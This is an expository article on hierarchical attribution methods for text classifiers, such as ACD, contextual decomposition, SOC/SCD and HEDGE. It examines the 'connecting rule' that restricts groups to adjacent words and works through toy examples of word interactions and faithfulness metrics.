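# Hierarchical explanations of text classifiers and the limits of grouping only adjacent words

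## Attribution hierarchies and the connecting rule

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a passage of text, such as positive or negative to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a text received a particular label by reading those weights. Attribution methods partly explain a prediction by computing attribution scores, which measure how much each word or group of words contributed to it. Hierarchical attribution methods join the words step by step into larger groups, up to the whole text, and score every group.

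The best-known hierarchical methods date from 2018 to 2020 and group only adjacent words. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this restriction the connecting rule and argued that it may keep an explanation from reflecting how the model reached its decision. To understand their objection, we need to know the problem that word groups were supposed to solve, which a two-word phrase can illustrate.

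### Two words that do not add up

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs a single number, above zero for praise and below zero for criticism. It outputs 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not", +2 for "interesting" and −1 for "not interesting". An explanation should account for why adding "not" to "interesting" changes the score from positive to negative.

Most attribution methods score single words and treat the scores as terms of a sum. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define an additive attribution as a constant and one score per word. Its estimate for any selection of words is the constant plus the scores of the words present. No additive attribution matches the toy classifier on all four texts. The classifier outputs 0 for the empty text, so the constant must be 0. It outputs 0 for "not" alone and +2 for "interesting" alone, so those must be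 the two words' scores. The estimate for the full phrase is then +2, but the classifier outputs −1. Changing the score of "not" to −3 corrects that estimate, but the estimate for "not" alone becomes −3 instead of 0.

The missing quantity is the interaction: the part of the joint effect of two groups that is not the sum of their separate effects. Write $v(A)$ for the model's output when it receives only the words in group $A$, and $v(\varnothing)$ for its output when it receives none. For two groups $A$ and $B$ with no word in common,

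$$\text{interaction}(A,B) = v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing).$$

The last term is added because $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ each include the model's output for an empty text, so subtracting both removes that baseline once too often. For the toy phrase, the interaction is −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3. If it were zero, the effects of the two words would add up. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) uses the same four-term difference, computed with various other parts of the text also present.

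The same problem occurs in real sentences. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film-review sentences and listed the words whose removal most improved a network's prediction of the correct label. One was "enjoying", in a negative review containing the words "i should be enjoying this". Another was "bonehead", in a very positive one about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues attributed the first to the modal verb "should", which makes the enjoyment hypothetical, and the second to a context that reverses the word's usual meaning. But they reached these explanations by reading the sentences. The score for "enjoying" covers only that word and doesn't show the role of "should".

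### Scoring a word by removing it

Every $v(A)$ requires running the model on part of a text, but an ordinary classifier has no built-in way to ignore a word. The usual solution is masking, which means deleting the unwanted words or replacing each with a padding token, a filler symbol that stands for no word. Chen and colleagues use padding. They also describe a method that takes more computation, in which the unwanted words are repeatedly replaced with random words from the dataset and the model's outputs are averaged.

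Leave-one-out, the simplest method that relies on masking, masks one word and takes the resulting drop in the model's output as that word's score. In the toy phrase, "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3 and "interesting" gets −1 − 0 = −1. The scores sum to −4 rather than the actual output of −1 because each includes the whole interaction between the two words.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the text. "Not interesting" is a small example. With all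 four versions of the phrase weighted equally, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.75 and scores of −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "interesting", and it misses each of the four outputs by 0.75.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to text, the Shapley value of a word is the average change in the model's output when that word joins the words already present, taken over every order in which the words could arrive. If $F$ is the set of all words in the text and $S$ runs over the sets that lack word $i$, then

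$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The number of sets doubles with every added word, so in practice programs estimate the sum from a sample.

The toy phrase has only two orders. "Not" changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −3 if it comes second, an average of −1.5. "Interesting" changes it by +2 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, an average of +0.5. The averages add up to −1, the output for the full phrase. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions at once. One of these, local accuracy, requires the scores and the constant to add up to the model's output on the full text. It doesn't require this for parts of the text. The Shapley values split the interaction of −3 evenly between the two words, so their estimate for "interesting"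 alone is +0.5, while the classifier's output is +2.

### Measuring whether the scores are right

Three methods have now produced two different sets of scores for a two-word phrase, and on real text nobody has the true answer to compare them with. Researchers want to know how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model did. This is different from how sensible it looks to a person, since a faithful explanation of a bad model may look absurd.

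The most common test of faithfulness in this literature is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which was originally developed for images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took the picture regions that a method ranked as most relevant, replaced them one by one with random pixels, and recorded how far the classifier's score had fallen after each step. The AOPC is the average of these falls over all steps and images. If the ranking is good, the score drops sharply early on, so the average is large.

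The version for text masks the top-scored words. Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\{\,p(\hat{y}\mid x_i) - p(\hat{y}\mid \tilde{x}_i^{(k)})\,\bigr\},$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $\hat{y}$ is the label that the model predicted for text $x_i$, $p$ is the probability it gave that label, and $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ is the same text with the top-scored $k$ percent of its words masked. There is no longer an area in this formula, only the fall at a single value of $k$. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, give the reason: a group in a hierarchy may hold several words, so a tester cannot always mask one more word at a time.

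Ju and colleagues report an AOPC(10) of 34.8 for leave-one-out on film-review sentences, meaning that replacing the top tenth of the words with padding tokens lowered the probability of the predicted label by 34.8 percentage points on average. They caution that AOPC tends to favour methods that themselves work by erasing words.

### From word scores to a tree of groups

The reversal in "not interesting" comes from the two words together, so scoring them as a pair can capture it. But a longer text has too many possible groups to inspect, and most of them are meaningless. In *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) proposed selecting a few groups and arranging them in a hierarchy, a tree of nested groups with single words at the bottom, the whole input at the top, and an attribution score for each group. Their method, agglomerative contextual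 decomposition, builds phrases up from single words.

The introductory example of an attribution hierarchy is a tree for the phrase "not very good". The bottom row has a score for each of the three words. Above it, "very" and "good" form a group with a strongly positive score. At the top, "not" is added to the group and the score becomes negative. A reader can see at which step the score changed sign and which two groups were combined there.

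Chen and colleagues make a similar case with "a waste of good performance", which a classifier labelled negative. LIME picks out the word "waste", which is correct but doesn't explain why the positive word "good" didn't count against that label. In their hierarchy, the highest-scoring group is "waste of good", which shows that the surrounding phrase overrode the positive meaning of "good".

In both examples every group is a span, an unbroken stretch of the text. This follows from the connecting rule, which allows a method to join two groups only if they are adjacent, meaning that the last word of one comes directly before the first word of the other. Single words are spans, and joining two adjacent spans makes a longer span, so a tree built from single words under this rule contains only spans. A method that starts from the full sentence and repeatedly splits each span into a left and a right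 part also produces only spans. In "not at all interesting", the words "not" and "interesting" therefore can't form a group without "at all".

Ju and colleagues coined the term "connecting rule" in an October 2022 preprint, which was published under a new title in the 2023 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. They claimed in the preprint that all existing hierarchical methods followed the rule, but in the published paper they claimed only that these methods tend to. The later wording is safer because Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Tsang and others that searched for interactions between any features at all, which required a great deal of computation.

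### Counting what the rule excludes

Allowing groups of non-adjacent words greatly increases the number of candidates to consider. A ten-word sentence has 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 spans, because a span is fixed by its first and last word. If any words can be grouped, each word is either in or out, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups, excluding the empty one. A twenty-word sentence has 210 spans and 1,048,575 groups.

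The gap is much wider for whole hierarchies. In a binary tree, every group larger than one word consists of exactly two smaller groups. Three words can form three such trees, one for each pair that could join first. For "not very good", the connecting rule permits the trees that start with "not very" or "very good" and forbids the one that starts by joining "not" and "good".

For trees of spans, the general count follows from the top of the tree. The first cut divides $n$ words into a left part of $k$ words and a right part of $n-k$, and each part then has its own trees independently of the other. If $T(n)$ is the number of trees for $n$ words, then $T(1) = 1$ and

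$$T(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} T(k)\,T(n-k) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{2n-2}{n-1}.$$

These are the Catalan numbers. For ten words, the formula gives 48,620 / 10 = 4,862.

For unrestricted groups it is easier to build the tree by adding one word at a time. A binary tree over $m$ words contains $2m-1$ groups, counting the single words and the full set. A new word can become the partner of any one of these groups, and each choice gives a different tree. The second word therefore has one possible place, the third has three, the fourth has five, and the tenth has seventeen. Every tree arises exactly once this way, since taking the words off again in reverse order retraces the choices. The total is the product of the odd numbers,

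$$1 \times 3 \times 5 \times \cdots \times (2n-3) = (2n-3)!!,$$

where the double exclamation mark denotes the double factorial, a factorial that skips every second number. Ten words have 34,459,425 trees of unrestricted groups, about 7,100 for every tree of spans.

No practical method inspects all of these. With the rule, a program that always takes the best available merge and never goes back compares nine adjacent pairs at the first step, then eight, and so on, for 45 comparisons in all. Without the rule, it compares 45 pairs at the first step and 165 over the whole run. The extra computation matters when each comparison needs several runs of the model, but the increase is less than fourfold, far below a factor of seven thousand, and is manageable for short sentences.

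A hierarchy also has to be easy for a person to understand. Singh and colleagues proposed, and later papers repeat, that it should display enough groups to reveal the important interactions but few enough to stay simple. Any binary tree over ten words displays 19 groups, ten of them single words, whether or not it obeys the connecting rule. The rule makes those groups easier to read, because each one is a continuous piece of the sentence and the tree sits above the text in its normal word order. It also excludes the 968 possible groups that have a gap in them.

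## Growing phrases from single words

The tree for "not very good" needs a score for each phrase in it. One way to score a phrase is to mask the other words, but then the model has to process fragments unlike the texts in its training data. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition to avoid this problem. The model runs on the complete text, and a second calculation tracks how much of each number inside the model comes from the chosen words. The phrase's attribution score is the part of the output that comes from those words.

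They developed contextual decomposition for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard model for text. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. At every step it multiplies old and new information by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each it keeps. The classifier computes its label scores from the state after the last word. Singh and colleagues extended contextual decomposition to other kinds of network and used its scores to build their trees.

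### Splitting each number in two

For a chosen phrase, contextual decomposition writes every value $h$ inside the network as

$$h = \beta + \gamma,$$

where $\beta$ is the part due to the phrase alone and $\gamma$ is the rest, including any joint effect of the phrase and other words. At the input, the numbers that encode a chosen word belong entirely to $\beta$, and the numbers that encode any other word belong entirely to $\gamma$. Each layer then needs a rule for passing the split on.

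A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$, a constant that doesn't depend on the text. Since $W(\beta + \gamma) + b = W\beta + W\gamma + b$, the phrase gets $W\beta$, the rest gets $W\gamma$, and only the bias is left to assign. Murdoch, Liu and Yu carry the bias along as a separate term. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the size of the two parts:

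$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.$$

An activation function $\sigma$ is harder to split because it bends its input. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so its output for a sum is generally not the sum of its outputs. Murdoch and colleagues take an average. If $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $b$ are the three terms that enter the function, the phrase's part of the result is

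$$\beta' = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+b)-\sigma(\gamma+b)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\beta+b)-\sigma(b)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is what the phrase adds when the other words are present, and the second is what it adds when they are absent. Their average is a Shapley value with two players, the phrase and everything else. Singh and colleagues found that this averaging rule worked badly on deep image networks, so they replaced it with $\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta)$ and assigned the rest of the output to $\gamma$.

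LSTMs also multiply internal values. If each factor is a sum $\beta + \gamma + b$, the phrase's part of the product is $\beta_1\beta_2 + \beta_1 b_2 + b_1\beta_2$. Any term that contains a $\gamma$ counts toward the rest, because it depends on words outside the phrase.

The toy classifier for "not interesting" is small enough to work through by hand. Let $n$ be 1 if "not" is in the text and 0 otherwise, and let $i$ do the same for "interesting". A network could produce the classifier's four outputs by multiplication:

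$$(2 - 3n) \times i.$$

To score "interesting" within the full phrase, we split both factors by source. The first factor is the sum of a bias of 2 and −3 from "not". The second is 1, which comes entirely from "interesting". The product 2 × 1 involves only "interesting" and a bias, so "interesting" scores +2. The product −3 × 1 also involves "not", so we assign it to the rest. "Not" scores 0 because no part of the second factor comes from "not" or a bias. When the chosen phrase includes both words, both products count and the score is −1. The interaction is therefore −1 − 0 − 2 = −3, the correct value.

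A different network gives the same four outputs using two ReLU units:

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(i) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(n + i - 1).$$

The second unit switches on only if both words are present. For "interesting", the first unit contributes 2 × 1 = 2. In the second unit, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the averaging rule gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.5, which becomes −1.5 after multiplying by the output weight. "Interesting" scores +0.5 in total, and the same calculation gives −1.5 for "not". The rules of Singh and his co-authors give the same scores because they split the bias of −1 evenly. The full phrase again scores −1, but this now equals the sum of the two word scores, so the interaction is now zero.

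So two networks with identical outputs get different explanations, only one of which contains the interaction. The method is supposed to reflect what happens inside the network, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that contextual decomposition is best suited to interactions that a network computes by multiplying. Murdoch, Liu and Yu built the method around the gates of an LSTM, which they regarded as the place where the network combines words.

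In their tests on LSTMs, the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite", while the older methods they tried rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also tested negation on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences with a sentiment label for every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. They chose short phrases in which one branch contained a word such as "not" or "lacks" and the other carried sentiment, then subtracted the scores of the two branches from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting interaction scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", whereas the scores from leave-one-out overlapped around zero. The two branches of such a phrase are always adjacent, so the test doesn't measure interactions between words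 separated by other text.

### From scores to a tree

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), the method of Singh and colleagues, uses these scores to decide which phrases to display. For text it works as follows:

1. Score every single word and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top groups out of the queue and add them to the tree.
3. For each group just taken, form candidates by adding one adjacent word, and put the candidates in the queue. A candidate's priority is its own score minus the score of the group it grew from.
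4. Go back to step 2, and stop once the tree has taken in all the words.

A setting $k$, fixed at 90 for text, controls how many groups leave the queue at a time. The published pseudocode selects the top groups by percentile, so it can take several phrases from a long queue and grow them in parallel, but it takes only the best one from a queue of three words.

The published tree for "not very good" has colours rather than numbers, so the scores here are invented. Suppose that "not" scores −0.5, "very" +0.3 and "good" +2, that "very good" scores +3, and that the whole phrase scores −1.5. "Good" leaves the queue first. Its only neighbour is "very", so the program forms the candidate "very good" with a priority of 3 − 2 = +1. That beats both remaining words, and "very good" joins the tree next. The only way to extend it is to add "not", which takes the score from +3 down to −1.5. The program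 makes this last join however large the drop, because the tree has to cover the full text. (The pseudocode omits some bookkeeping, such as discarding a single word once a phrase has absorbed it.)

Singh and colleagues call the priority an interaction score, but unlike the interaction defined earlier, it includes the added word's own score, because it subtracts only the score of the old group. Of the +1 priority for "very good", +0.3 is the separate effect of "very" and +0.7 is interaction. A word with a high score of its own can therefore enter a phrase early even if it doesn't interact with the words already there.

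The program never considers "not good", although the scoring method allows it. Singh and colleagues define their decomposition for any set of input features. Even the original LSTM formulas, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu wrote for contiguous phrases, use a word's position only to determine whether it falls inside the phrase. ACD requires adjacency only in step 3. If that step included every unused word as a candidate instead of just the neighbours, the same scores and queue would produce groups with gaps. A three-word group in a ten-word sentence would then have seven candidates instead of at most two, and scoring each one takes about as much computation as one run of the model.

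ACD trees can help locate an error. An LSTM labelled one negative review as positive, and the review's tree contained a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a negative one, "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". Each phrase's score had the correct sign, but the score went wrong where the two were joined, which suggested to Singh and colleagues that the network had learned a spurious positive interaction between them.

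### Eleven students and a damaged network

To find out whether the trees help people, Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students at their university who had all taken a machine learning class. The students saw explanations from ACD and three methods without a hierarchy: plain contextual decomposition, occlusion (also called leave-one-out), and integrated gradients, which scores words by how the output responds to small changes in the input. The survey covered film reviews from SST, handwritten digits from MNIST, and photographs from ImageNet.

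In one task the students had to pick the more accurate of two networks. The researchers made the worse network by shuffling a quarter of the SST model's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. For each question a student saw both networks' explanations for two texts. Each network had labelled only one of the texts correctly, and not the same one, so students could not identify the better network by counting mistakes. Each student answered three such questions per method and dataset, or 36 in all.

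On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD and plain contextual decomposition. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than contextual decomposition without the tree. For text, the study therefore supports the scores more than the hierarchy. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than chance, and comparisons between it and the other methods gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. On MNIST, all four methods did about equally well. Each result is based on only 33 answers, three from each of eleven people.

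In the other task, students ranked the four explanations of a single prediction by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than every other method on film reviews and on ImageNet (p below 0.005), with an average rank of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. All the predictions were correct and came from the undamaged networks, so trust was the right response. But the students couldn't see whether an explanation matched what happened inside the network, so a tidy but unfaithful tree might have ranked just as high.

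### The same word in another sentence

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected to the scores themselves. They argued that a hierarchical explanation needs scores with two properties. The first is non-additivity: a phrase's score must not simply be the sum of its words' scores, or the tree would add nothing to a list of words. The other is context independence. If $\phi(p, x)$ is the score of phrase $p$ in text $x$, then for any other text $\tilde{x}$ that contains the phrase,

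$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x}).$$

Even in an explanation of one particular text, a phrase's score should not depend on the words around it. To see what happened when two phrases joined, the reader compares the score of the joint phrase with the scores of its two parts. The difference is the interaction only if each part's score describes that part on its own. If the score of "interesting" already includes some of the effect of "not", the comparison counts that effect as part of "interesting" rather than as part of the interaction.

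Contextual decomposition has this problem because its averaging rule contains $\gamma$, which comes from the surrounding words. ACD's proportional split of the bias also contains $\gamma$. In the ReLU version of the toy classifier, "interesting" scores +0.5 next to "not". Next to a word with no effect on the classifier, such as "film", it scores +2, because $\gamma$ is 0 and the second unit contributes nothing. The difference of 1.5 is half of the interaction between "interesting" and "not", and the other half goes into the score for "not".

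Jin and colleagues remove the influence of the surroundings by averaging over many different surroundings. For a phrase $p$, they replace the $N$ words next to it on either side with other plausible words, mask the phrase, and record the change in the model's output $s$. The score is the expected change:

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\bigr].$$

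Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the $N$ neighbouring words, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements for them, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is masked too. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with $N = 1$, the program generates variants such as "The film is very funny" and measures how the output for each variant changes when padding replaces "very". The replacements come from a language model, which estimates which words are likely in a given position. Jin and his co-authors trained it on the classifier's training texts.

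They turned the definition into two algorithms. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) applies it directly. With a set $\mathcal{S}$ of sampled replacements and padding tokens $0_p$ in place of the phrase,

$$\phi(p, x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta, p\}};\, \hat{x}_\delta;\, 0_p)\bigr].$$

SOC needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) keeps the layer-by-layer split but changes the rule for activation functions. It records the values $h$ that enter each function across the sampled texts and computes

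$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_h|} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{S}_h} \bigl[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{S}_h$ is the set of recorded values. The $\gamma$ of the original sentence no longer appears.

SOC comes close to the right interaction for the toy phrase. Suppose the language model generates ten neighbours for "interesting". Nine have no effect on the classifier, and the tenth is "not". Masking "interesting" changes the output from +2 to 0 in nine cases and from −1 to 0 in one, so its score is (9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = +1.7. If one of ten neighbours generated for "not" is "interesting" and the others have no effect, "not" scores −0.3. The phrase scores −1, so the interaction is −1 − 1.7 + 0.3 = −2.4, compared with a true value of −3. Both versions of the network give the same result.

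The drawback of a fully context-independent score is that it describes what a phrase usually does to the model's output, not what it did in the sentence being explained. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are global explanations arranged to explain a single prediction. In "i should be enjoying this", "enjoying" would get its ordinary positive score, and the effect of "should" would appear only further up the tree, in a group that contains "should be enjoying".

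This method also builds in adjacency more deeply than ACD does, because Jin and colleagues define a phrase as the words from position $i$ to position $j$ and its context as the words next to that span. This definition doesn't cover a group of words with a gap in it. Extending it would require choosing whether to resample the words in the gap or leave them as they are. The trees come from either an existing grammatical parse or ACD's clustering procedure.

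### How SOC and SCD performed

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets: SST-2, which is SST with only positive and negative labels; Yelp reviews of businesses; and TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two people or things in a sentence. On each dataset, they explained the predictions of a one-layer LSTM and of BERT, a pretrained twelve-layer transformer. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pass information directly between any two positions in a text. For SOC and SCD, they sampled 20 replacements for the words within ten positions of the phrase.

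To evaluate each method's scores for single words, they trained a linear classifier with one fixed coefficient per word and correlated the scores with those coefficients. For phrases, they correlated the scores with the human sentiment ratings in SST. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines integrated gradients with Shapley values. Direct Feed runs the model on the phrase alone and uses the output as the phrase's score.

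| Correlation | Direct Feed | Occlusion | GradSHAP | CD | ACD | SCD | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 phrases, BERT | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| SST-2 phrases, LSTM | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 words, BERT | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 words, LSTM | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Yelp words, BERT | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
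| Yelp words, LSTM | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TACRED words, BERT | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TACRED words, LSTM | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Here CD is plain contextual decomposition, and ACD refers to the modified scoring rules, not to the trees. Both did poorly on BERT, where SOC and SCD did far better. On the LSTMs, SOC and SCD had a much smaller advantage over CD. ACD did worse than CD on every LSTM, which is hard to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' remark that their changes made little difference on small sentiment models.

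These correlations are weaker evidence for hierarchical explanations than they seem. On BERT, GradSHAP matched SCD's correlation for phrases even though it only adds up word scores. The word benchmark also favours context independence, because a linear classifier gives each word the same coefficient in every sentence. A method that averages over contexts will produce scores similar to those coefficients, even if the average is a poor guide to the sentence being explained. The phrase ratings record how a phrase sounds to people, so a high correlation with them is evidence that the scores are sensible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

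On the SST-2 LSTM, Direct Feed matched SOC on phrases. Jin and colleagues showed why resampling is still useful by training another LSTM on the usual texts plus isolated words with inverted labels. The new network was just as accurate on full sentences, but Direct Feed's correlations fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. A model's output for a fragment can be a poor guide to how it treats the same words in a sentence, and this also applies to $v(A)$ in the definition of an interaction.

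In another experiment relevant to the connecting rule, Jin and colleagues varied how far from the phrase they resampled the context, up to about fourteen words away. The correlations rose as the radius grew and then levelled off, which they took as support for their hypothesis that words usually don't interact with words far away. That reading is reasonable, but a few sentences with an important long-distance interaction would barely affect a correlation averaged over a whole dataset. A limit of several words is also much looser than adjacency.

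The trust study followed the design used for ACD. On SST-2 with BERT, judges saw all four methods' scores as colours on the same parse trees, so they compared scores, not tree shapes. SOC had an average rank of 2.77 out of 4 (higher is better), SCD 2.64, ACD 2.40 and GradSHAP 2.19, and SOC's lead over ACD was significant at the 5% level. On TACRED with the LSTM, where clustering built the trees, SCD had the highest average rank at 3.23, followed by SOC at 2.80, contextual decomposition at 2.43 and Direct Feed at 1.60. In one TACRED example, SCD picked out "a sister" followed by the second person's name as evidence that two people were siblings, and plain contextual decomposition did not.

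Transformers have since largely replaced LSTMs, and contextual decomposition has been put to other uses. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) applied a generalised version to an LSTM language model and found evidence that the model treated singular and masculine as defaults. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added rules for attention and used the extended method to find the internal components that carry out a given task. In this version, $\beta$ can start as any chosen part of any value inside the network, so it need not correspond to a phrase. More recent decomposition methods for transformers include *DePass* (2025) and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026).

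## Splitting a sentence from the top, or along a given tree

ACD grows phrases from single words, while HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation) starts with the whole text and cuts it into smaller and smaller spans. Chen and colleagues designed HEDGE to need only the model's outputs, so unlike contextual decomposition, it works with any classifier. Three other methods, LS-Tree, GrammarSHAP and the SHAP library's partition explainer, compute scores for a tree that another program has built from the text, rather than searching for one themselves.

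### Cutting at the weakest interaction

At every stage HEDGE has a partition $\mathcal{P}$ of the text, which is a set of spans that together cover each word once. The first partition has one member, the whole text. The program then repeats three steps until only single words are left:

1. For each span in the partition, and each point between two of its words, estimate the interaction between the piece on the left and the piece on the right.
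2. Make the cut with the lowest estimate.
3. Give each of the two new spans an attribution score.

The first two steps amount to solving

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{P}}\;\min_{j}\;\phi\bigl(s_{\text{left of } j},\, s_{\text{right of } j}\bigr),$$

where $s$ is a span, $j$ a cutting point inside it and $\phi$ the estimated interaction. If two pieces barely interact, their effects nearly add up, and the explanation loses little by showing them separately. Words that depend on each other stay together longest. A ten-word sentence takes 45 comparisons, as many as joining adjacent groups from the bottom.

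For $\phi$, Chen and colleagues use the Shapley interaction index from game theory. It takes the four-term difference that defines an interaction and averages it over different selections of the surrounding text. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two pieces, $R$ the set of other spans, and $q$ the number of spans in $R$. Then

$$\phi(A,B) = \sum_{S \subseteq R} \frac{|S|!\,(q-|S|)!}{(q+1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup A\cup B) - v(S\cup A) - v(S\cup B) + v(S)\bigr],$$

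where $v$ is the probability of the predicted label when padding replaces everything outside the listed spans. The weights add up to 1, and selections of each size have the same total weight.

Each span added to $R$ doubles the number of selections. When a twenty-word text has only one pair of words left to split, $R$ has 18 spans and 262,144 possible selections. Each selection needs four runs of the model, so a single cut would take more than a million runs. HEDGE therefore limits $R$ to the $m$ spans next to $A$ and $B$, with $m = 2$ in all the experiments. This leaves at most four selections. Those with neither neighbour or both have weight 1/3 each, and the two with only one neighbour have weight 1/6 each. A cut then takes at most 16 runs.

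The attribution score of a span doesn't use $\phi$ or the neighbours. HEDGE runs the model on the span alone and compares the output for the predicted label $\hat{y}$ with the highest output for any other label:

$$\text{score}(s) = f_{\hat{y}}(s) - \max_{y' \neq \hat{y}} f_{y'}(s).$$

With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, this is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how confidently the model would give the span the same label as the full text. The surrounding words can't affect the score, so it meets Jin and colleagues' requirement of context independence in the simplest way. But HEDGE also shares the weakness they demonstrated in Direct Feed, which runs the model on fragments too.

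### "A waste of good performance", cut by cut

The published tree for this phrase shows scores as colours, but we can still work out how it begins. Its highest-scoring group is the three middle words, "waste of good". The program can isolate them only by cutting off both "a" and "performance", so these must be the first two cuts, in some order.

Some invented numbers show why a program would choose them. Suppose a classifier gives the negative label a probability of 0.50 when it sees only padding, 0.90 when it sees "waste", 0.20 when it sees "good" and 0.95 when it sees both. "Performance" lowers the probability by 0.05 if "good" is also present and otherwise does nothing. "A" and "of" never have any effect. The full phrase then gets 0.90, and the first step compares four cuts:

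| Cut | Whole phrase | Left piece alone | Right piece alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / waste of good performance | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a waste / of good performance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.35 |
| a waste of / good performance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.35 |
| a waste of good / performance | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

The two cuts that separate "waste" from "good" have by far the highest interaction. The cut before "performance" has the lowest, −0.05, so the program splits off "performance" first. At the second step, it averages over runs with "performance" masked and runs with it visible. Cutting after "a" gives 0 and the other two cuts give +0.35, so the program splits off "a" next, leaving "waste of good". This phrase scores 2 × 0.95 − 1 = +0.90, compared with +0.80 for "waste" and −0.60 for "good".

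The example also shows that the published formula doesn't match its description. Chen and colleagues describe the chosen cut as the weakest interaction, but the formula minimises $\phi$ rather than its absolute value, so it chooses −0.05 over 0. Here this changes only the order of the first two cuts. It could matter more when a model wrongly labels a review negative despite partly accounting for the negation in a phrase like "not bad". "Not" and "bad" would then have a strongly negative interaction for the predicted label, and the formula would separate them early, even though a reader would want to see their joint effect.

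### Adjacency in the cuts and in the estimates

Cutting a span always produces two shorter spans, so every HEDGE tree obeys the connecting rule. In the example above, "waste" and "good" stay together only because "of" stays with them.

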